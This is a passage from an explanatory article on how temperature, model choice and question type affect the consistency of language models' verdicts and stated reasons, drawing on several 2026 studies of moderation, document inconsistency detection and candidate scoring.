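Averages over many cases can also hide changes in individual verdicts. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) gave four models 730 clinical cases, some involving genetic resistance to a treatment, three times each at temperature 1. How often a model endorsed treatment despite resistance changed by at most 4.8 percentage points between repeats, but all three repeats agreed on only 75.6% to 88.8% of cases, depending on the model. For a yes-or-no verdict, this means two runs agree on about 84% to 93% of cases. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, found no significant difference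 in eleven models' results between temperature 0 and the temperatures their vendors recommend, but this doesn't show whether individual answers changed.

Numerical scores can vary far more than verdicts. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a model scored 30 chatbot answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between the answers' mean scores and their intended levels was about 0.88 at all three temperatures. A higher temperature would therefore matter little to an employer who averages several scores, but it could change many more verdicts for one who applies a cutoff to a single score.

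The ratings that Brousse and Radpour collected barely changed between temperatures 0 and 2 because, as they explain, the model put nearly all of its probability on one answer. Temperature can have a larger effect when the probabilities are spread out. Suppose that at temperature 1 a rationale opens with one of three reasons, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Two runs then open with the same reason 38% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers this only to 35%, but lowering it to 0.5 raises it to 50%, and lowering it to 0.2 raises it to 85%. Temperature should therefore affect the choice of reasons mostly at the lower end of the scale, where it hardly affects a firm verdict.

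### Temperature and the reasons

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, measured both verdicts and reasons. Their models read 891 documents, about half of which contained one sentence that contradicted the rest. The model first said whether each document contradicted itself, then quoted the sentences that served as evidence. This is similar to moderation, where a model flags a post and points to the offending passages.

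The researchers ran each document several times at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 and took the majority verdict. When the verdict was yes, they pooled every sentence that any run had cited. Accuracy hardly changed with temperature, staying at 74.4% for GPT-4o and going from 63.7% to 63.0% for Llama 3.2 90B, but the pooled lists of evidence grew. The table gives the average number of sentences in these lists, along with the number in a single answer at temperature 0.

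| Model | Documents flagged | Single answer at 0 | Pooled runs at 0.5 | Pooled runs at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correctly | 2.11 | 3.00 | 3.54 |
| GPT-4o | wrongly | 2.22 | 3.64 | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | correctly | 2.33 | 3.94 | 4.34 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | wrongly | 2.61 | 4.85 | 5.26 |

When GPT-4o wrongly flagged a document, the pooled list of sentences it cited across repeated runs was 26% longer at temperature 1 than at 0.5. For Llama, the increase was 8%. On these false alarms, the pooled runs at temperature 1 cited about twice as many sentences as a single answer at temperature 0, so someone who read only the single answer would miss about half of them.

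A pooled list can grow because each run cites more sentences or because the runs cite different ones, and the averages don't separate the two. Slight misquotations could also add to the count if the pooling treated them as new sentences. Still, the result shows that verdicts can stay about as accurate while the list of evidence cited for them grows.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the extra sentences were rarely helpful and suggest a lower temperature, but their results are slightly more favourable to the higher temperature than this suggests. Among the documents that GPT-4o correctly flagged, the pooled list included the contradictory sentence 70.6% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 76.0% at temperature 1. In a second set of documents with two contradictory sentences each, GPT-4o did not find a larger share of those sentences at the higher temperature.

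For both models, false alarms produced longer lists than correct flags, probably because a consistent document contains no sentence that settles the matter, so the model can choose among many weak candidates. In screening, rejections that the file doesn't really support would probably also produce longer lists.

In *LIFT*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) measured only stated reasons. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to predict a truck's collision risk from ten variables, such as how much its speed varied during the trip. In a separate step, they gave the model trips that were known to be high-risk and asked which variables explained the risk, so the outcome was the same in every trial.

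The researchers repeated this ten times at each of several temperatures and ranked the variables by how many trips the model cited them for. At temperature 1, the counts for some leading variables overlapped considerably from trial to trial, so their order could change. As the temperature fell towards 0.01, the ranking became steadier, but the model cited fewer variables. Low temperature apparently made the reasons more consistent partly by removing the less common ones. The researchers chose 0.5 as a compromise and averaged the results of ten trials.

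The ranking adds up citations over all trips, so it could stay steady while the variables blamed for any one trip changed.

### A moderation audit with the decision fixed

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, come closest to testing temperature in real screening with the verdict held fixed. They used moderation decisions from Reddit, where they work. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite received the post, the rules and a decision to approve or remove the post, and had to judge whether the rules supported that decision. It wrote out its logic, cited a rule, said whether the opposite decision could also be justified, and then rated the decision as clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible.

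One study ran 100 contested cases 1,000 times each at four temperatures. Half had looked unstable in an earlier test and half had looked stable. At temperature 0.1, the most common rating made up at least 95% of the runs in only 27 cases. In 50 cases, it made up less than 80%.

| Result | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of the defensibility score | 0.183 | 0.220 |
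| Unstable half: cases called indefensible in 10–90% of runs | 62% | 78% |
| Stable half: cases called indefensible in 10–90% of runs | 26% | 36% |

The score in the first row estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely the decision is to be defensible. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the score's spread by only a fifth, so most of the instability was already present at 0.1.

So much variation at such a low temperature is better explained by the order of the output than by a single choice. The model writes its logic before its rating, so a near-tie anywhere in the argument can change the rating. For a single choice between two options to split 80/20 at temperature 0.1, the options would have to be almost tied at temperature 1, at about 53/47.

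O'Herlihy and Català attribute the instability mainly to ambiguous rules. They note that the unstable cases remained about one and a half times as variable as the stable ones at every temperature, whereas sampling noise alone should have made the two groups converge. This shows that some cases are inherently harder for the model to judge, but the difficulty could come from either the rules or the model, which is small and designed to be cheap.

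O'Herlihy and Català also report that at temperature 0.1 the approve or remove decisions never changed, while the reasoning was unstable in half of the cases. The decisions could not change because they were part of the input. The instability in the reasoning is informative, but it concerns ratings, not lists of reasons. If the model rates a removal as clearly justified in one run and indefensible in another, it can hardly be relying on the same argument, but it might cite the same rule both times and read it differently. The model's uncertainty about which rule to cite comes closer to measuring reasons. The cases with the most uncertain citations at temperature 0.1 were largely the same at temperature 1, with a rank correlation of 0.878. However, they measured that uncertainty token by token, so it includes uncertainty about wording.

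### Differences between models

Pawar and colleagues used one protocol to compare the reasons given by several 2026 models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. Each named three factors from a fixed list. Across all pairs of models, the average overlap in factors was 0.676 when they recommended financial advisors and 0.729 when they scored risky prompts.

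The first figure includes six pairs that compare GPT-5.4 with itself at different levels of effort, and these averaged 0.827. The other 22 pairs average about 0.63, so two different models typically share about two of their three reasons. Choosing at random from the 18 fields would give a Jaccard overlap of only 0.11. The figure for risky prompts is less impressive, because choosing three at random from a prompt's three or four risky passages would give an overlap of at least 0.625 on average.

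These figures measure agreement between models, not how consistent each model is across repeated runs. Pawar and colleagues resubmitted the same inputs when choosing their prompt, but they report the instability only as an average over models. That average doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 gives more consistent reasons than GPT-5.4, or whether reasoning before the answer makes the reasons more consistent. A search found no study that makes these comparisons on screening cases with the same verdict.

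In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini Flash 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all in reasoning mode, answered the same 44 questions about a research paper. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.586, compared with 0.664 for repeated runs of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's answers were almost as similar to Claude's (0.629) as to its own from other runs. Switching models therefore changed the text only slightly more than rerunning DeepSeek did, though DeepSeek was the only model run repeatedly.

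Reasoning mode seems to change few verdicts. In *GYROval*, models made the same choice with and without it on 90% to 97% of items. The average similarity between two models' reasoning texts ranged from 0.576 to 0.733. These scores compare each model's average text over many items, so they don't show whether two models gave the same reasons for a particular choice, or whether one model would give the same reasons again.

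Using the same temperature for every model doesn't make the comparison fair. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* reports that GPT-4o's outputs varied noticeably more between runs than GPT-4's at a temperature of 0.7. Other models ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models repeatedly on an economics exam, therefore attributes these models' inconsistency to their default sampling. A company that buys such a model also gets its default variation, so the default setting is often the one worth testing.

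Consistent reasons are not always a good sign, because a model may give them when it hardly distinguishes between cases. When Hu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B without training it on truck data or including a summary of safety research in the prompt, it cited the same two variables for every high-risk trip in most trials. Adding either the training or the summary led it to cite a wider range of variables. Similarly, a lender that chose the model whose rejection letters vary least could end up with one that cites debts whatever the file contains.

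### Why open questions vary more

The research-paper study sorted its questions by type, which makes the effect of the task visible. All figures are text similarities.

| Question type | Repeated runs of DeepSeek | Four different models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (one question, asking for the paper's reference) | 0.921 | 0.959 |
| Descriptive ("what" or "which") | 0.750 | 0.666 |
| Evaluative (judging the paper's reporting) | 0.586 | 0.459 |
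| Explanatory ("why" or "explain") | 0.551 | 0.474 |

According to the paper, answers vary more for explanatory questions than for descriptive ones because an explanatory question requires the model to weigh several causes and build an account of them, so many different answers are acceptable. The answer to a descriptive question is in a particular passage, which each run can find.

The answers to one explanatory question, about how data had shaped the simulation in the paper, show that the content can change along with the wording. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude mentioned triangular distributions, a simple way to represent uncertain durations, and said that the researchers had only small samples. Gemini instead said that the first results didn't match real performance, so the researchers let simulated staff swap roles. Both accounts could be true, but they have no reason in common. The study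 doesn't report a similar comparison between runs of one model.

The model's answers varied most between runs, with a similarity of 0.355, on a question about why something had *not* been done or used. Papers seldom explain this, so the model had little to quote. Its reasons for rejecting an applicant who lacks something may also vary because there is little to quote, unless the criteria name the missing item.

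Answers can also differ in text even when the verdict is simple. Answers to the two yes-or-no questions, which allowed some elaboration, had a similarity of only 0.528 between models. The test used one research paper, and its similarity measure captures overlap in topic more than agreement in meaning. The results are better evidence for the ranking of question types than for how much rejection letters would vary.

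O'Herlihy and Català audited 37,286 decisions from AskReddit, one of Reddit's largest communities, and found that more precise rules make screening decisions less ambiguous. They gave the model either the rule headings alone, the headings with short descriptions, or the full rules with exceptions and examples. The share of decisions where the model labelled the opposite decision as also justifiable fell from 18.2% with headings alone to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full rules. For removals, the share fell from 32.0% with headings alone to 10.2% with either of the longer versions. Vague rules affect removals more because a removal needs a rule that authorises it, while an approval only needs the absence of a violation.

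This experiment measures ambiguity in the verdict, not variation in the reasons. But it suggests that lenders and employers could make their models' explanations more consistent by writing clearer criteria, because a rule that decides the case is also the obvious reason to cite.

The subject of a case can matter more than the temperature. Larsen grouped the harmful requests by keyword and compared their stability over 20 runs at mixed temperatures. Stability averaged 0.990 for requests about self-harm and 0.568 for requests for copyrighted material. Larsen suggests that the models have clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether requests for copyrighted material count as harmful. A model's average stability therefore depends heavily on which cases a researcher includes.

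### Stored explanations

A company can avoid visible variation by saving the first explanation and returning it whenever someone asks again. *Is the Reasoning API Deterministic?*, a help page from HrFlow.ai, describes such a system in software that scores job candidates and explains the scores. Each candidate profile and each job has a key. When a request repeats a pair of keys, the software returns the stored explanation without running the model again. HrFlow.ai calls these results "100% reproducible".

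Returning the same stored text each time doesn't show that a new run would agree with it. If the invented lender had stored run 5, every later request would return the missed payment and low savings, and the applicant would never read about her debts, which the other four runs all cite. The measured overlap would be 1 even if the model picked its reasons at random. Storage is still useful, because a candidate who asks twice gets the same answer and the company has a record of what it said.

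HrFlow.ai says that a new key triggers a fresh run even if the text is identical, and that the output may then vary slightly. An employer who lists the same job twice could therefore give one candidate two different explanations. The company describes the differences in scores as typically minor but publishes no figures on how often the reasons change. An auditor with access could measure this by entering the same candidate and job under twenty new pairs of keys, since repeated requests under the old keys would only return the stored text.
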